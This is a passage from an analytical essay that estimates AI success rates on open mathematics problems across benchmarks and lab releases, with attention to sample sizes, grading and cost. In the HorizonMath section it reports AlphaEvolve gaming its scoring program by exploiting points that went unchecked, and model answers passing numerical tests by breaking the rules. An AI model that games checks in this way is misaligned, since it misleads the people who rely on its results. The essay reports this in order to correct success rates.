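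Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, thought the unsolved problems were further from the published literature, not necessarily harder, according to 王 (2026), in *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉*. Problem 2 fits her explanation. Its contributor, Richard Schwartz, had answered the question of how short a strip of paper can be and still form a Möbius band in a paper published in 2025, and the problem is a variant of that question. All three successful systems adapted his proof. Schwartz expected that a good graduate student who knew the proof could solve the new problem fairly quickly, but that someone who didn't might need years.

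### The third batch

In October 2026, the organisers tested five systems on ten new problems, this time with human proofs of up to 12 pages. They deducted points for wrong answers to encourage systems to leave a problem unanswered when they couldn't solve it. First Proof (2026) announced that ProofCouncil, now running mainly on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine problems and that GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven. Together, the five systems solved all ten.

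The cost per solved problem also fell. ProofCouncil cost $1,888 to run, or about $210 per solved problem, down from about $530 in June. GPT-6 Astra cost $36 in total, or about $5 per solved problem, compared with about $23 per solved problem for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro earlier.

First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) also included Humanize, a harness built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model (anyone can download and run it). Humanize cost about $2,000 to run, and all its submissions contained major errors. Reviewers thought it was generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025.

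OpenAI's models scored 5 in June and 7 in October, but the problems, the page limit and the scoring had all changed. With ten problems in each batch, a difference of two could easily be luck. The integer-sequence conjectures make the case for real improvement much stronger, because newer models did far better on the same list.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a higher score on the second batch in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*. Their harness, Ansatz, passed all ten problems, including Guth's, by their own criterion, with nine full solutions and a partial answer to the coin problem. But an AI model checked these answers, and some came from continued searches, so the score isn't comparable with the referees' verdicts. First Proof had also published the human solutions on 10 June, so any later run could be contaminated.

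### What ten problems can show about a subfield

ProofCouncil's proof about the stochastic equation is enough to refute a claim that AI can't do research-level work on stochastic PDEs. But the ten-problem test included only one such problem, so it can't show how often AI would succeed on them. Even a system with a true success rate of 10% would have a one-in-ten chance of solving that problem.

Testing more systems on the same problem doesn't help much in estimating the success rate for a subfield. From four attempts at problem 4, we learn more about that problem but very little about others in metric geometry. The attempts also aren't independent, since three of the four systems used the same main model.

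The second batch had two problems in metric geometry, by arXiv's classification. Problem 2 had three passes out of four, and problem 4 had none. A test with only one of them would have given a misleading picture of the subfield. The most obvious difference is that problem 2 had a published proof to adapt.

Even the overall score is imprecise. If we treat the third batch as a random sample of similar problems, ProofCouncil's score of 9 out of 10 has a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to nearly 100%. We would need about 40 problems from each subfield to distinguish reliably between a success rate of 30% in one and 60% in another.

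Comparisons between systems are more informative, because all the systems get the same problems. Of the nine problems that both ProofCouncil and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro answered in June, ProofCouncil passed six, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed four of those six. This is weak evidence by itself, but ProofCouncil also beat its main model in October.

### ProofCouncil on researchers' own questions

ProofCouncil's developers also tried the system on 33 open problems, 30 from researchers and three from the Erdős catalogue. They had asked everyone in ETH Zurich's mathematics department for problems, and received some from other institutions as well. They sent the 30 answers to the researchers who had supplied the problems, and 21 had replied by the time of the paper.

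| Researcher's verdict | Problems |
|---|---|
| Complete solution | 5 |
| Possibly complete, still being checked | 2 |
| Useful partial progress | 8 |
| Correct, but little progress | 4 |
| Misread the problem and solved an easier one | 2 |
| No reply yet | 9 |
| **Total** | **30** |

The success rate among the 21 reviewed answers is 24%. Over all the answers, it would be 17% if the nine unreviewed answers and the two possible solutions were all wrong, and 53% if all 11 were right. Researchers may reply sooner when an answer looks good, which would make 24% too high.

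ProofCouncil's answers were more reliable than those Feng and colleagues got from Aletheia in December 2025, when mathematicians found fundamental flaws in over two thirds of the answers they could judge. None of the 21 reviewers of ProofCouncil's answers found a mathematical error in one presented as a solution to the stated problem. Misinterpretations like the two in these answers are harder for ProofCouncil to prevent than mathematical errors, because the part that checks a proof uses the same interpretation of the question as the part that writes it.

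The 30 problems aren't a random sample of open problems, since researchers chose which ones to send. The conditions also varied. The developers used feedback from early runs to improve the system, three problems in one run hit technical errors, and the limit on rounds of work rose from 10 to 200 for the last run. The rate is best read as an estimate of how likely a mathematician was to get a solution by sending in their own question in spring 2026. Each attempt cost about $213, or around $1,300 per confirmed solution.

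A similar version of ProofCouncil passed 60% of the First Proof problems in June. The gap between that rate and the 24% on open problems suggests that problems with a known short proof are considerably easier for AI, even when both kinds come from working mathematicians.

### OpenProblemBench

Li and colleagues took their 82 problems from the research literature. Each model attempted each problem once, and this table shows how many each of the four AI judges considered solved.

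| Model | GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | Kimi K3 as judge | GLM-5.3 as judge | Qwen3.8-Max as judge | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 13 | 9 | 9 | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 6.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.4% |

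All four judges ranked GPT-6 Astra first, so its lead is fairly secure, but its success rate is less certain. All four accepted eight of its answers (10%), and at least one accepted 15 (18%). GPT-5.6 Sol accepted all 15, so the judges disagreed only on the seven that at least one other judge did not accept. Experts could start by checking those seven.

The third batch of First Proof gives some reason to prefer the lower figures. Its human reviewers found major errors in every submission from the Kimi K3 harness, whereas the AI judges here credited Kimi K3 with three to seven solutions. The problems and software differed, so both results could be right, but AI judges may also be too generous.

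The counts of partial progress are even less informative. The judges recorded partial results in 2,095 of 2,296 reviews (91%), of which 768 were trivial, 1,252 nontrivial and 75 breakthroughs. They found nothing new in only 44 reviews. Because nearly every attempt earned some partial credit, on a list that includes Goldbach's conjecture, this credit is a poor measure of how close the models came to a solution.

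GPT-6 Astra solved eight of the 36 physics problems (22%) and one of the 46 mathematics problems (2%), as graded by Qwen3.8-Max. If problems in the two fields were equally likely to be solved, a gap this wide would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But Li and colleagues attribute the gap at least as much to their choice of problems as to any difference in the model's ability.

In mathematics, choosing problems whose solutions are easy to check led to broad, long-standing conjectures that are simple to state, such as the Collatz conjecture, Tutte's 3-flow conjecture on graphs, and the question of whether the Euler–Mascheroni constant is irrational. Many of the physics problems ask for an extension of a particular construction to cases that an earlier paper had left out. Perhaps only a handful of people had ever tried some of the physics problems, far fewer than the generations of mathematicians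 who have failed to prove Goldbach's conjecture.

The labels also exaggerate the difference, because at least five of the eight solved physics problems are essentially mathematics. One, which a mathematician could easily have classified as combinatorics, comes from the study of ice. It concerns networks in which every point has d links, where d is even. Linus Pauling's formula estimates the number of ways to put an arrow on each link so that every point has as many arrows in as out. The problem was to determine whether the formula's error per point, on a logarithmic scale, approaches zero as d grows, however large the network is. GPT-6 Astra proved that it does, with a bound that shrinks like the cube root of (log d)/d.

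I think the explanation based on problem choice is right, and it applies equally within mathematics. GPT-6 Astra solved only one mathematics problem, one of eight in geometry and topology, by refuting a proposed extension of the volume conjecture about knots. It solved none of the 12 in combinatorics, but this is not evidence that AI is worse at combinatorics than at topology. Those 12 include several famous conjectures, and a system with a true success rate of 20% would still solve none of 12 problems about 7% of the time.

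### Conjectures from recent papers

Jenne and colleagues avoided the bias towards famous problems by drawing 200 conjectures at random from recent papers. With up to three attempts per conjecture, OpenAI's models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. Of these 125 answers, 105 (84%) passed an AI check, which is about 52% of the conjectures. This rate is much higher than the one on OpenProblemBench, but no expert has checked the answers, and the researchers warn against treating them as newly solved open problems.

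Many of the counterexamples were easy to find. The first two attempts produced 64 counterexamples and 44 proofs, and an AI reviewer judged that about 60% of the counterexamples that passed the check would be on a specialist's standard list of things to try. Some of these probably exploit a careless statement of the conjecture. Others may correctly refute a conjecture that its author had never seriously tested, since mathematicians sometimes publish conjectures hoping that somebody else will work on them.

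The stronger GPT-6 Astra Pro made a third attempt at the conjectures that the first two attempts had not resolved. It produced 11 proofs and only six counterexamples. The reviewer thought that five of the six counterexamples needed a non-obvious choice. Seven of the 11 proofs built on work from the earlier attempts.

The researchers found that nine of the proved conjectures had already been settled in a revised version of the original paper or in a later one, although the model gave an independent argument in three of those cases. Other proofs followed easily from published results. Removing the nine from both the numerator and the denominator lowers the rate only slightly, to 96 out of 191, or 50%. That is still an upper limit. Experts could get a reasonable estimate of how far below it the true rate is by reviewing even 40 of the remaining 96 answers, picked at random.

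## Success rates on problems that ask for a construction

A short program can check the answers to some open problems, without a referee or a Lean proof. On one list made up mostly of such problems, an AI system improved on the best known answer about 30% of the time. On another, the best model solved about 6% of the problems that were still open.

### Easy to check, hard to find

A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of plus and minus signs in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. The rows ++++, +−+−, ++−− and +−−+ make one of order 4. Above order 2, the order must be a multiple of 4, and mathematicians have long conjectured that a Hadamard matrix exists for every multiple of 4. Until August 2026, 668 was the smallest multiple for which nobody had found one.

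To check a proposed matrix of order 668, a program compares 222,778 pairs of rows, which takes a laptop about a second. There are 2^446,224 possible matrices, far too many to try them all, so a successful search needs some idea that narrows them down to a tiny family of promising ones.

Nechita (2026), in *New Hadamard matrices*, reports that Levent Alpöge announced a Hadamard matrix of order 668 on X in August 2026, along with matrices for all the other missing orders up to 2000. Alpöge credited two other people and Claude. Some of Nechita's colleagues were annoyed by mathematics announced in a single tweet, but a matrix like this needs no accompanying proof, since anyone who has it can check it.

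If no matrix of order 668 had existed, the program could not have shown this, and its failed attempts would have looked like a weakness of the AI system. The general conjecture is still open despite the new matrices, because infinitely many orders remain unsettled.

### AlphaEvolve on 67 problems

The early large-scale test of AI on constructions used Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried it on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. In its usual mode, the search works like this:

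1. A person writes a scoring program and a simple starting program, often with some advice on how to approach the problem.
2. A language model receives some of the better-scoring programs so far and writes altered versions of them.
3. Each new program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to look for a better object than the best one found so far.
4. The scoring program measures what it found, and the most successful programs become the starting point for the next round.

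The language model writes search programs because proposing objects one at a time would be far too slow and expensive. A single call to the model can produce a program that tests millions of objects.

For some problems, the researchers wanted a construction that works at every size, so they scored each program on many sizes. One such problem is to find the smallest possible Kakeya set, which is a set that contains a line in every direction, in a p × p × p grid of points where p is a prime and lines wrap around at the edges. When p is one more than a multiple of 4, AlphaEvolve found a set with at most p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points, or 53 of the 125 points when p = 5. The previous best bound had the same first two terms, so the improvement was very small. For one of the Kakeya constructions, Gemini Deep Think proved a formula for the size, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean.

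Georgiev and colleagues describe their results problem by problem and don't give totals. They say that AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known answer in most cases and improved on it in several. It improved on about 20, according to a post by Wagner, a member of the team, in *Researchers tested Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve AI coding agent on 67 mathematical problems*, which is about 30% of the 67 problems. If "most" means at least 34, AlphaEvolve fell short of the best known answer on no more than about 13 problems, or 19%.

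In an earlier test, from May 2025, AlphaEvolve beat the best known answer less often, on 20% of more than 50 problems, and matched it on about 75%, according to *Google's AlphaEvolve uses LLMs and evolutionary code to solve complex math*. The two tests used different lists of problems, so the difference in rates doesn't show whether the system got better.

The results can't support a comparison between subfields either, but two examples show what AlphaEvolve achieved in them. In analysis, it beat the record on an inequality about how a function overlaps with its own reflection. The best possible constant was known to lie between 1.28 and 1.50992, and any suitable function gives an upper bound on it. The cheapest way to beat the old upper bound cost a few dollars in calls to the language model. This earns partial credit because the exact constant is still unknown. In combinatorics, AlphaEvolve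 found the best arrangement of tiles for a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which earns only matched credit because the answer was already known.

The list deliberately mixed unsolved problems with solved ones, whose answers could not be improved, so AlphaEvolve must have improved the answers to more than 30% of the problems where improvement was possible. It probably fully resolved a much smaller share of the open problems, since a better bound seldom settles a problem.

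Human advice also made a large difference. In one experiment, the task was to find a small Nikodym set in a q × q grid. In such a set, every point of the grid has a line through it whose other points all belong to the set. When q is a perfect square, mathematicians know of sets that leave out about q^(3/2) points. AlphaEvolve's first sets left out far fewer, on the order of q log q. The researchers then told it that the better size was possible, without saying how to reach it, and it eventually found several constructions of that size. They could give this hint only because somebody had already solved the problem, whereas on an open problem even an expert wouldn't know what size to aim for.

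Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert in the problem used it. They think it is best at finding constructions that were within reach of known ideas but would have taken people too long to work out. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

### HorizonMath

AlphaEvolve sometimes raised its score by exploiting a weakness in the scoring program. For example, if a function had to be positive everywhere but the program tested it only at certain points, the system could make it negative between those points. Results from the HorizonMath benchmark can be used to estimate how much such exploits can inflate a success rate.

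The latest version, from Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, has 113 problems. Ten of them already have solutions and serve to calibrate the test. The problems fall into three classes:

- **Closed forms.** The model has to find an exact formula for a number that mathematicians can calculate to many decimal places.
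- **Better bounds.** It has to find an object that beats the published record.
- **Existence.** It has to find an object that nobody has yet found, such as three 10 × 10 Latin squares that are compatible in a certain way. A Latin square contains each symbol once in every row and column, and two are compatible if laying one on top of the other produces every possible pair of symbols exactly once.

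HorizonMath's AI checker rejects copied digits and answers that break other rules, for example by calculating the number step by step instead of giving a formula. The last column below shows what the success rate would have been without this check, counting every answer that passed the numerical test.

| Model | Solved problems (10) | Unsolved problems (103) | Rate on all 113 | Rate without the rule check |
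|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol Max | 7 | 6 | 12% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 6 | 4 | 9% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 | 3 | 7% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 0 | 3% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 0 | 3% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 | 0 | 3% | 8% |

Without the rule check, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex would have seemed twice as good as GPT-5.6 Sol Max, although it solved fewer problems. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the check may reject some valid answers. Even so, a lax checker could easily affect a comparison between models more than any real difference in their ability does.

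The best rate on the unsolved problems is 6 out of 103, or 5.8%, with one main attempt per problem. Four of the six solutions are closed forms, for problems from special functions and physics. The other two are better bounds, for problems about Ramsey numbers (combinatorics) and thin triangles that overlap as much as possible (geometry). No model solved an existence problem. None of the six solved problems is in the benchmark's top difficulty level, which is for potential major breakthroughs.

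One closed form shows how a numerical match can lead to a proof. The problem was to find a formula for an integral whose value is about 1.77425. GPT-5.4 Pro proposed

Γ(1/4)²/(8√π) + Γ(3/4)²/√π

where Γ is a standard function that extends factorials to fractions. The formula agrees with the integral to 140 digits, and Wang and colleagues also give a derivation of it. Experts verified all six solutions.

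### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Wang and colleagues used AI agents to collect a long list of candidate problems from the literature, and experts then narrowed down the list. Epoch AI asked mathematicians for the problems in FrontierMath: Open Problems. The set started with 14 problems in early 2026 and had grown to 50 by the end of July.

An editorial board sorts the problems into four tiers of significance, which Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines roughly as follows.

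| Tier | What a solution would mean |
|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | It answers a question at least ten years old that two or more independent teams have worked on |
| Solid result | A strong researcher in the area would be happy if this were their typical work |
| Major advance | A typical mathematician in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note |
| Breakthrough | A typical mathematician in any area would want to know about it |

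The problems are hard for people. Contributors to the first 14 problems guessed how long the best-placed mathematician would have to work full time for an even chance of solving one. Their answers ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, though many of them thought these guesses might be no better than noise.

The set is weighted towards combinatorics and number theory, where the answer is often a finite object or a short list of whole numbers. For example, Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank* requires an elliptic curve and at least 30 independent rational solutions to its equation. A program can check an answer quickly, but such a curve may not exist.

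Epoch AI runs leading models on each problem four times, and each run can produce up to a million tokens (short pieces of text). It doesn't publish a percentage score for each model, because it retires a problem as soon as somebody solves it.

The first solution came in March 2026, when Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, who had earlier used ChatGPT on Erdős problems, got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve a problem from the mathematician Will Brian. It concerns hypergraphs, which are sets of points with certain groups of points marked out. The goal is to find how many points a hypergraph can have if every point belongs to some group and, whichever groups we select, no more than n points lie in exactly one of the selected groups. For n = 2, a hypergraph can have three points, with each pair forming a group. Selecting one or two groups then leaves two points in exactly one selected group, and selecting all three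 leaves none.

The task was to write a program that beats the known construction by some fixed percentage from n = 15 onwards. For n = 15, the known construction had 43 points. Brian had wondered whether the model's approach might work, but it had seemed hard to carry out.

Epoch AI then gave the problem to other models, four times each. Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each solved it twice, Claude Opus 4.6 solved it once, and GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 never did. Any of the three successful models could have failed if tested only once.

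In July, Epoch AI removed the hypergraph problem because it wasn't notable enough, and says this judgement doesn't depend on the AI solution. A problem it removed in March for a similar reason also has an AI-generated solution. Both decisions may well be right, but if Epoch AI reconsiders whether problems are notable mainly after AI solves them, minor problems that AI can't solve will stay in the set and lower the success rate.

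People working with AI have since solved harder problems. Apart from the Hadamard matrix, these include the following.

| Problem | Subfield | Tier | Who solved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the 2-adic absolute Galois group explicitly | Number theory | Solid result | David Turturean, mainly with GPT-5.6 Pro |
| Find a polynomial whose roots have the symmetries of the Mathieu group M23 | Number theory | Major advance | Huang and colleagues, with AI |
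| Find an election with no fair committee | Social choice | Major advance | Becker, Greger and Peters, with GPT-6 Astra |
| Prove that ζ(5) = 1 + 1/2⁵ + 1/3⁵ + … is irrational, using a recurrence | Number theory | Breakthrough | People and AI together |

The tiers reflect how much mathematicians would value a solution, and they poorly predict which problems AI can solve. The proof about ζ(5) settled the main question behind a problem in the breakthrough tier, while Epoch AI's *Littlewood Polynomials with Large Normalized Mahler Measure*, an analysis problem in the moderately interesting tier, is still listed as unsolved.

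Credit for these solutions was hard to assign. Epoch AI first recorded the M23 problem as solved by humans, because one of the researchers said it would probably be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI contributions. A day later, it provisionally recorded the Hadamard problem as solved by AI. In September it added a "human + AI" label for solutions that AI didn't find by itself but that people probably wouldn't have found without AI. Epoch AI suggests counting these as AI solutions in analyses that allow only two categories.

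By October 2026, at least four of the 50 problems on the July list (8%) had been resolved: the Hadamard, M23, committee and ζ(5) problems. That doesn't include the Galois group problem, whose solution appeared a few days before Epoch AI announced the expanded list. The teams used different models and gave them different amounts of help, so the 8% isn't a success rate for any one system. Epoch AI keeps the current total on the benchmark's main page.

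### Correcting for unsolvable problems

The committee problem turned out to have no solution of the kind requested. Each voter approves some of the candidates, and a committee is unfair if some group of voters could do better with its proportional share of the seats. For example, if 100 voters elect a committee of ten, a group of 30 voters has a share of three seats. The committee is unfair if there are three candidates such that each voter in the group approves more of those three than of the ten committee members.

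One task was to find an election in which every possible committee is unfair. Epoch AI's *The Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* reports that GPT-6 Astra and its human collaborators proved no such election exists. The checking program therefore could not have accepted any answer, but Epoch AI still marked the problem as solved.

Epoch AI estimates that 10–40% of the 50 problems are unsolvable, because either no answer exists or the answer is too large to check. If so, the four resolved problems make up 9–13% of the 30 to 45 solvable ones, compared with 8% of all 50.

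That correction is wrong because the numerator still includes the committee problem, which the smaller denominator is supposed to exclude. The ζ(5) result doesn't fit either, because Epoch AI's *Apéry-Style Irrationality Proofs via Linear Recurrences* asks for a particular kind of proof and the successful proof was a different kind. Nobody knows whether a proof of the requested kind exists.

There are two consistent ways to calculate the rate:

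| What counts as success | Resolved | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any answer to the underlying question, including a proof that no object exists | 4 | 50 | 8% |
| Only an object of the kind requested, if 10% of problems are unsolvable | 2 | 45 | 4.4% |
| Only an object of the kind requested, if 40% are unsolvable | 2 | 30 | 6.7% |

The uncertainty about unsolvable problems matters, but no more than the choice of what counts as a solution. FrontierMath Erdős mostly avoids this uncertainty because it also counts a disproof as a solution.

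Another option is to remove doubtful problems later. In September, Epoch AI dropped a problem that asked for a counterexample in algebraic combinatorics, because it was no longer confident that there was a counterexample small enough to check. Comparisons of success rates from before and after such a removal should use only the remaining problems.

### What these tests leave out

Most open problems in algebra, analysis and topology require a proof about every object of a certain kind, so there is no construction for a program to check. A benchmark could require a counterexample instead, but this is only useful if the conjecture has a reasonable chance of being false.

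Even when a problem asks for an object, a program may be unable to check it. One of Epoch AI's original problems asked for an algorithm that decides whether changing a single crossing unties a given knot. A correct algorithm has to work for every knot, but a program can only test it on some of them. This problem and one about surfaces with many singular points were the two that Epoch AI dropped in July because their checkers were unreliable. The benchmark therefore lost one problem in topology and one in geometry, areas where it already had few.

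In analysis, the object is often a function with infinitely many values. AlphaEvolve could work on such problems only after the researchers replaced the functions with finite approximations, which can leave the kind of gap that the system exploited. Problems that ask for an infinite family of objects are also difficult. Epoch AI's programs test the family at sizes too large for a brute-force search. Passing these tests is strong evidence that the construction works in general, but it doesn't prove it.

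There are exceptions in all three areas. The M23 problem is largely about algebra, the Littlewood problem is about analysis, and the benchmark includes a problem whose solution would disprove a famous conjecture about four-dimensional spaces. But these problems are unusual for their subfields because a program can check the answer. Epoch AI acknowledges that AI may be especially good at such problems.

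## Results released by laboratories and solved problems on famous lists

Most of the famous problems that AI has solved were never part of a benchmark. Laboratories picked these problems themselves and chose which results to publish, so a success rate is harder to calculate. But the results cover parts of algebra, analysis and topology where a program can't check the answer. OpenAI's largest release, in October 2026, implies a success rate of about 6% for full solutions. Lists of well-known problems provide a second measure, the share that anybody has solved. On one list of 100 problems, 32 were solved within six months.

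### Ten results from August 2026

The ten results OpenAI published on 1 August 2026 cover high-dimensional geometry, coding theory, group theory, operator algebras, combinatorics and several parts of theoretical computer science. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, nobody had made progress on the main question behind any of the results for at least ten years. An internal version of Astra, then the company's next major model, found the arguments. People used the same model to turn the arguments into manuscripts, and the model then wrote each argument in Lean.

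Ehrhart's volume conjecture is the easiest of the ten to picture. If a convex shape in the plane (one without dents) has its centre of mass at a point with whole-number coordinates, and no other such point lies inside it, its area can't exceed 4.5. Ehrhart conjectured that the maximum volume in n dimensions is (n + 1)ⁿ/n!, and the model settled the question for every n.

Three of the ten results, on sphere packing, error-correcting codes and arithmetic circuits, improve earlier bounds and get only partial credit. A fourth is also a bound but gets full credit because it settles Erdős problem 183, which is about a rate of growth.

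OpenAI calls the ten "a selection" and doesn't give the number of failures. According to a comment in the newsletter Understanding AI, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown mentioned that the company had tried other problems without success, including the Millennium problems. The commenter guessed that the success rate was at most 1–5%.

The published cost also leaves out failed attempts. Finding the ten solutions took roughly $2,000 of computing at OpenAI's prices for its Sol model, or $200 each. If each failed attempt also cost $200, the company would have spent $4,000 per solution at a success rate of 5%, and $20,000 at 1%.

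### The success rate in October 2026

OpenAI's October release of 722 manuscripts in 372 groups came from about 4,000 attempted problems, according to TechSpot and The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026), which both attribute the figure to the company. OpenAI announced that its repository would include statistics on the number of problems attempted.

The resulting rate of 9.3% includes partial results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI classes 63% of the 372 results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions to special cases, and that 42% come with a complete Lean proof. The success rate would be about 5.9% if only full solutions counted, and about 3.9% if only results with a complete Lean proof counted.

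| What counts as a success | Groups | Share of about 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Any released result | 372 | 9.3% |
| Full solution | About 234 | 5.9% |
| Complete Lean proof of a full or partial result | About 156 | 3.9% |
| Full solution with a complete Lean proof | About 98 | 2.5% |

The last row is an estimate that assumes full and partial results were equally likely to have a Lean proof.

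One of the partial results concerns the Hadwiger–Nelson problem. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website that covers part of the release, lists a proof that five colours aren't enough for the plane, which leaves six and seven as the possible answers.

Even 5.9% is rough, because a group doesn't always correspond to a single problem. The group on the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about the difficulty of finding approximate solutions to optimisation problems, also contains separate proofs about several well-known tasks, such as dividing a network in two so that as many links as possible connect the two parts. Two other groups together make up one result on the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, a Millennium problem about elliptic curves, and one of them also contains a proof of Dorian Goldfeld's 1979 conjecture. Counting problems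 instead of groups could raise or lower the rate.

The conditions also varied somewhat. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reported that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. But OpenAI says that the best-known one, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, did not come from its standard procedure. Leech and colleagues infer that it used far more computing power than the others.

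The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. Leech and colleagues estimate that this cost between $100 and $1,000, but stress that the estimate is rough. If all 4,000 attempts cost that much, OpenAI spent between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution. Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark run cost around $12,000 per solution, which is within that range.

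The 6% rate is also between GPT-6 Astra's 3% on Bloom's conjectures and its 14% on OpenProblemBench, though the October model was different and OpenAI chose the problems. Leech and colleagues mention that an earlier OpenAI announcement had a rate of 45%. The drop from 45% to 6% does not show whether the model got worse unless the two sets of problems were equally hard.

The model seems to have done better on important problems than on the rest. Leech and colleagues count 90 apparent proofs of problems on ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), a list that language models ranked by comparing problems in pairs. That is 18% of the list, about twice the share for the release as a whole, and the rate would be higher if OpenAI didn't try all 500. If important problems are harder, one would expect a lower rate. OpenAI may have spent more on them or tried them repeatedly, and the 90 may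 include proofs of special cases.

### Lean proofs, corrections and withdrawals

机器之心's *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026), a Chinese guide to the release, reports that about 60% of the groups of October results have a Lean proof, compared with Leech and colleagues' 42%. The figures probably differ because the higher one includes groups in which only some of the claims have a Lean version.

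Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. Checking this is quick for some results. The statement about the zeta function is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the function, so there is little room for a mistake. Results in manuscripts without Lean proofs are less certain, and OpenAI warns in its notes that some of these manuscripts "could have issues".

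OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). *Mathslopapocalypse* (Grossman, 2026) notes that it also revised 14 others. Together these are 2.4% of the manuscripts. The true share with errors could be much higher, since few people could have read more than a handful of the papers by then. However, new mathematics normally needs some repairs, and a repaired proof still counts as a success.

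All three withdrawals came from one sign error. It invalidated the argument in one manuscript, and the other two used a construction that depended on that argument. Other results in the release also depend on each other. For example, one manuscript proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other manuscripts in the release, so a serious error in either would undermine it.

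### Fields in the October release

The 372 groups cover 17 fields. Theoretical computer science has 40 groups, combinatorics 37 and number theory 31. The other 14 fields, which include geometry and mathematical physics, account for 264 groups, or 71%. The release is much broader than the benchmarks, where combinatorics and number theory usually dominate.

These counts can't be turned into success rates for each field, because the figure of 4,000 covers all fields together. Comparisons between fields also depend on whether they use groups or papers. Combinatorics and theoretical computer science have almost equal numbers of groups, but the computer science groups contain 73 papers and the combinatorics groups only 50. Computer science's large lead in papers mostly reflects how the model divided up its work.

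The importance of the results also varies widely within a field. One group in combinatorics consists of counterexamples to Sidorenko's conjecture, a central question about how often a small graph must appear inside a large one. Another consists of a winning strategy for Snaky, a relative of noughts and crosses in which one player tries to mark a snake of six squares.

### The 100 most-discussed open problems

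A fixed list of famous problems avoids some of these difficulties, because laboratories don't choose what is on it. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months before the analysis appeared on 2 December. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, when the most resolved in a single year was four.

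At most 31 problems were resolved in those 34 years, an average of about 0.9 a year. Resolving 32 in half a year is at least 70 times faster. Ranking problems by mentions may exaggerate the difference, since a conjecture proved in 1995 had less time to collect mentions as an open problem and might not make the top 100. But a few missing problems could not explain most of such a large difference.

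Older data on how long conjectures last point to a similar ratio. Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, collected conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014, updated their status in 2020, and estimated the share still unresolved at each age. The data fit an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years, which means that half of the conjectures remained open 117 years after someone posed them. The share of 100 such problems that we would expect people to resolve in six months is

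1 − 2^(−0.5/117) ≈ 0.3%

or about a third of one problem. At that pace, resolving 32 of the 100 would take about 65 years.

Bergal warns that the conjectures people remember aren't typical. An old conjecture may be more likely to stay famous if someone eventually proved it, which would make the estimated half-life too short. Very hard problems are also more likely to become famous, which would make the estimate too long for ordinary conjectures. Neither bias is likely to be close to a factor of 100.

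The 32% combines the work of different systems and people, as does the 25% of Bloom's 68 conjectures that had solutions by late October, so neither figure is the success rate of a single system or person. The laboratories have probably tried most of the 100 problems many times, so the chance of success on a single attempt must be much lower. A ranking by mentions also favours conjectures with well-known names, which are easier to count, and those that other papers often assume, such as the Riemann hypothesis.

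Even so, 32% is far below some predictions. In August 2026, the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki suggested that by the end of the year AI would solve 99% of the questions then open.

djbinder also tested the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, and found no support for it. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the results that people obtained over the past decade. The October release has almost the same share, with 78 counterexamples in 372 results (21%).

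Both figures are far lower than the 56% in Jenne and colleagues' test on conjectures from recent papers, where 70 of the 125 proposed answers were counterexamples. The most likely explanation is that people have spent decades looking for easy counterexamples to famous conjectures, while many recent conjectures have not been tested this way.

### The Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP

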